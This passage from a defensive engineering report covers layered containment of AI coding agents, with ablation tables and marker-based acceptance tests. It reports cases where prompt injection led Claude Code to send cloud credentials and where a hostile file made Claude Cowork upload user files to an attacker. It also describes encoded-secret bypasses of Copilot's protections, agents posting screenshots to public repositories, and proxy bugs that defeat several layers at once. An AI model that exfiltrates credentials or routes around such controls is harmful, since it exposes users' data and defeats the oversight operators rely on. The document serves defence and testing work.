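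| Changing a build script | The policy check holds the change | A chance to hide a flaw in ordinary source code |
| Leaving files for later jobs | The host destroys the microVM | Another chance if a second agent reads the same issue |
| Going unnoticed | The log store links each record to the task | Time, until somebody acts on the records |

The design has to assume that an attacker can steer the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, placed among ordinary setup steps. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect.

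Cutting the number of readable repositories from 200 to one helps more than cutting the token's lifetime from 12 hours to 15 minutes, because the shorter lifetime mainly protects against later use of a leaked token.

The attacker can read the issue page but not the private repository, so private code hidden in the patch stays inside the shop unless the shop later publishes it. A reply written by the agent on the issue page could leak private code, as in GitLost, so a developer should write the reply or the shop should use a fixed message.

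### Removing one layer at a time

The next table is a thought experiment. Each row removes one layer and leaves the others working.

| Layer removed | What the attacker regains | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Credential broker, with the token placed in the microVM | A usable token | The token covers one repository for 15 minutes, and the proxy blocks the obvious ways to send it out |
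| One-repository limit | Access to all 200 repositories | The proxy and the review of the patch |
| Outbound proxy | A way to send out one repository | The microVM contains no tokens and no other repositories |
| Repository gateway, with the agent writing directly to GitHub | Unchecked changes and a choice of destination | The token's narrow permissions |
| Policy check | Changes to build scripts that look routine | The developer's review |
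| New microVM for each job | Other jobs' files and a way to influence later jobs | The proxy and the policy check |
| Log store | A better chance of going unnoticed | Every other layer |

The one-repository limit and the proxy are largely independent, since the limit controls what the attacker can take and the proxy controls where the attacker can send it. But if the broker, proxy and gateway run on the same host as the microVM, a script that escapes the isolation boundary to that host can take over all three, so the shop should run them on another machine.

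The gateway also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Glow Labs found images from over 300 organisations, including customer billing records. Agents working from the command line couldn't attach screenshots to a code review, so some posted them in public repositories. 93% of cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames. In the shop's design, the task fixes the destination, and the microVM has no account with which to create another repository.

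Layers that look separate can share a weak point. The proxy in Tracekit Box, a system that runs each agent job in a microVM, checks destinations and inserts credentials. *Tracekit Box* reports that this proxy misread one unusual form of web request. It could add a real credential to a request addressed to another site, and some servers would have forwarded the request there. The log would have named only the approved site. This one bug could defeat the credential limit, the destination limit and the record of what happened. The developer found it by fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed input) and fixed it.

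GitHub Agentic Workflows also has defences that can fail together. A single list of permitted domains controls both the firewall and the filter that removes web links from incoming text, so a bad entry weakens both. An AI reviewer checks the agent's output for leaks and malicious code, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads the agent may well mislead the reviewer too.

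Researcher Aonan Guan got past three protections in GitHub's Copilot agent in a single attack, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. The first removed secrets from the processes that ran commands, but the parent process still had them. The second scanned the output for secrets but missed encoded ones. The third, a firewall, limited connections but allowed ordinary uploads to GitHub. All three were meant to contain credentials already on the agent's machine. A credential broker outside that machine would have left Guan with much less to steal.

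Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, measured what happens when layers are missing. The study tests Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a macOS prototype that confines a coding agent and sends every file, program and network request through a broker. The broker works out which file or program a request will actually reach, because an innocent-looking filename can lead to a protected file. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several configurations. A list of approved commands and sites let 66 succeed, and adding a typical command sandbox still let 56 succeed. With ZTAC, 2 succeeded and 14 waited for a person's decision. Commey then removed defences singly and in pairs:

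| Defence removed from ZTAC | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sandbox around the agent itself | 10 |
| Human approval for sensitive requests | 18 |
| Special restrictions on git | 1 |
| Sandbox around programs the broker starts | 2 |
| Git restrictions and program sandbox together | 5 |
| Safe method of opening files | 0 |
| Ban on starting further processes | 0 |
| Safe file opening and process ban together | 1 |

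Removing either the safe method of opening files or the process ban alone did not let the attack through, because the other still stopped it. With both removed, the attack succeeded in all ten trials. A deployer who tests layers only one at a time could mistake a useful backup for a useless layer and discard it. ZTAC trusts the broker and the macOS kernel throughout, so the experiment does not show what happens if either fails.

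### Four published systems

Terok's components are the closest to those in the shop's design. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) say they first expected a container to be enough, then added a firewall, a credential vault and a git gateway. The agent works freely on the gateway's copy, and the user decides what reaches the real repository. They match these safeguards to 12 pairs of a risk and an asset. In one pair, the vault and the firewall both protect the key for the language model. Their threat model excludes container escapes and a compromised host.

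Tracekit Box restricts outside communication more tightly. Its microVM has no network card and communicates with the host through a few fixed channels. A separate program, the signer, must approve and sign each command from the host, each outgoing connection and each file change before it takes effect. If the signer stops, the work stops too. The system doesn't record every process inside the microVM or check what the agent sends to an approved site. A valid signature shows that nobody altered a record after signing, but not that the job was harmless.

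*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform for organisations that run many agents. Each running agent can reach only the services that a policy permits and has its own network identity, which the platform deletes when the agent stops. Secrets go to the separate containers that run tools, not to the agent's container. But Agyn reattaches an agent's saved disk when a conversation resumes, so a hostile file could survive, which the shop's design prevents.

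| System | What its developers tested | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Terok | No reported tests | Attacks, speed and completed tasks |
| Tracekit Box | 13 scripted checks, all passed, and 15 fuzzing targets that exposed nine flaws, all fixed | A capable agent trying to escape, speed, and use on many machines |
| Agyn | A comparison of its features with four other platforms | Attacks, speed and completed tasks |
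| ZTAC | 74 attacks, 46 single operations and 7 longer workflows | A real agent, human reviewers, larger projects and escapes from the macOS sandbox |

Agyn's comparison provides little evidence about security, because Benkovich and Valkov filled it in themselves and used one symbol for both partial support and unknown status. They also list unfinished work, including narrower network policies. ZTAC has the best evidence of the four, but Commey designed both the system and the attacks used to test it. While building the tests, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC. One flaw left an approval valid after a script changed which file the approved name pointed to.

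### Acceptance tests with marker data

The shop can check its own deployment with markers, which are unique, meaningless strings that no real file contains. After employees discussed the harmful prompt on Slack, where some internal agents could read it, Anthropic put a marker in the thread to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

| Test | The layer passes if |
|---|---|
| Put a marker in a second private repository and try to read it from the microVM | The marker never enters the microVM |
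| Give the broker a dummy token and search the microVM for it | The search finds nothing |
| Send a marker to a test server by web request, name lookup and direct address | The server and its name server receive nothing |
| Try to upload a marker to a second account at an approved service | The account stays empty |
| Ask the agent to share a screenshot that contains a marker | No new repository or public link appears |
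| Put a marker in a build script, have someone approve it, then change the file | The policy check demands a new approval |
| Leave a marker in one job's files and search for it in the next job | The search finds nothing |
| Give an investigator a marker from a test patch | The logs alone lead to the right issue and script |

The approved-service test comes from a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. The proxy had to allow requests to Anthropic's own service. A hostile file supplied the attacker's key for that service, and Claude used it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The isolation worked, but the proxy checked only the destination. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token. The shop can avoid this problem because its control loop contacts the model, so the microVM doesn't need to.

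Scripts should run most of these tests directly, without the model. The tester should look for the marker at its destination, as Commey did, instead of relying on the broker's reply. It also helps to run each test once in a separate test system with the layer switched off. If the marker still doesn't arrive, the test is broken.

The shop should also repeat the outbound tests with the marker encoded and split into pieces. Both attacks that beat ZTAC sent an encoded or split secret to an approved site, and scanning for known patterns missed them. If an approved site accepts arbitrary text and an outsider can read it there, the shop has to remove the site or keep private data out of the job.

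### What the layers cost

The delay is small. A request through ZTAC's broker took about 4 milliseconds, and starting Python took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. If a repair job made 500 requests and started Python 100 times, this would add about 4 seconds. But ZTAC's broker handles one request at a time, so a long-running program holds up every other agent that shares the broker.

Failed tasks are a bigger drawback. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, while the weaker configurations completed everything. One failure involved a build that starts other programs, and another involved creating a separate Python environment. Both tasks are common in software repair. The shop's design should avoid most such failures, because programs can start others freely inside a microVM and the gateway checks its own copy of the finished patch. Other tools may still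 fail. GitHub found that many coding agents are built to run with full access to the machine and break in a simple container, so it makes some of the host's programs available to them.

The layers also take up people's time. ZTAC requested approval 8 times in 46 operations, and Commey did not test how carefully people would answer. A sandbox can reduce the number of requests. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts after adding one to Claude Code. With a gateway, a developer reviews one finished patch instead of every step, though Vyskočil and colleagues admit that deliberately hidden flaws are hard to spot.

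Upkeep may be the largest burden. Someone has to update the list of protected files whenever developers adopt a tool that runs files automatically. Commey kept finding new ways around the rules as the set of attacks grew. In Anthropic's experience, established isolation software held up while the company's own additions failed, so the shop should write as little of the proxy, broker and gateway as it can. The shop may also need new monitoring, because the virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside it.

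Each of these changes is a reason to repeat the marker tests, which takes little time once they are automated. Tracekit Box runs its 13 checks after every code change, and they take 28.5 seconds, including downloading an image and starting the microVM.
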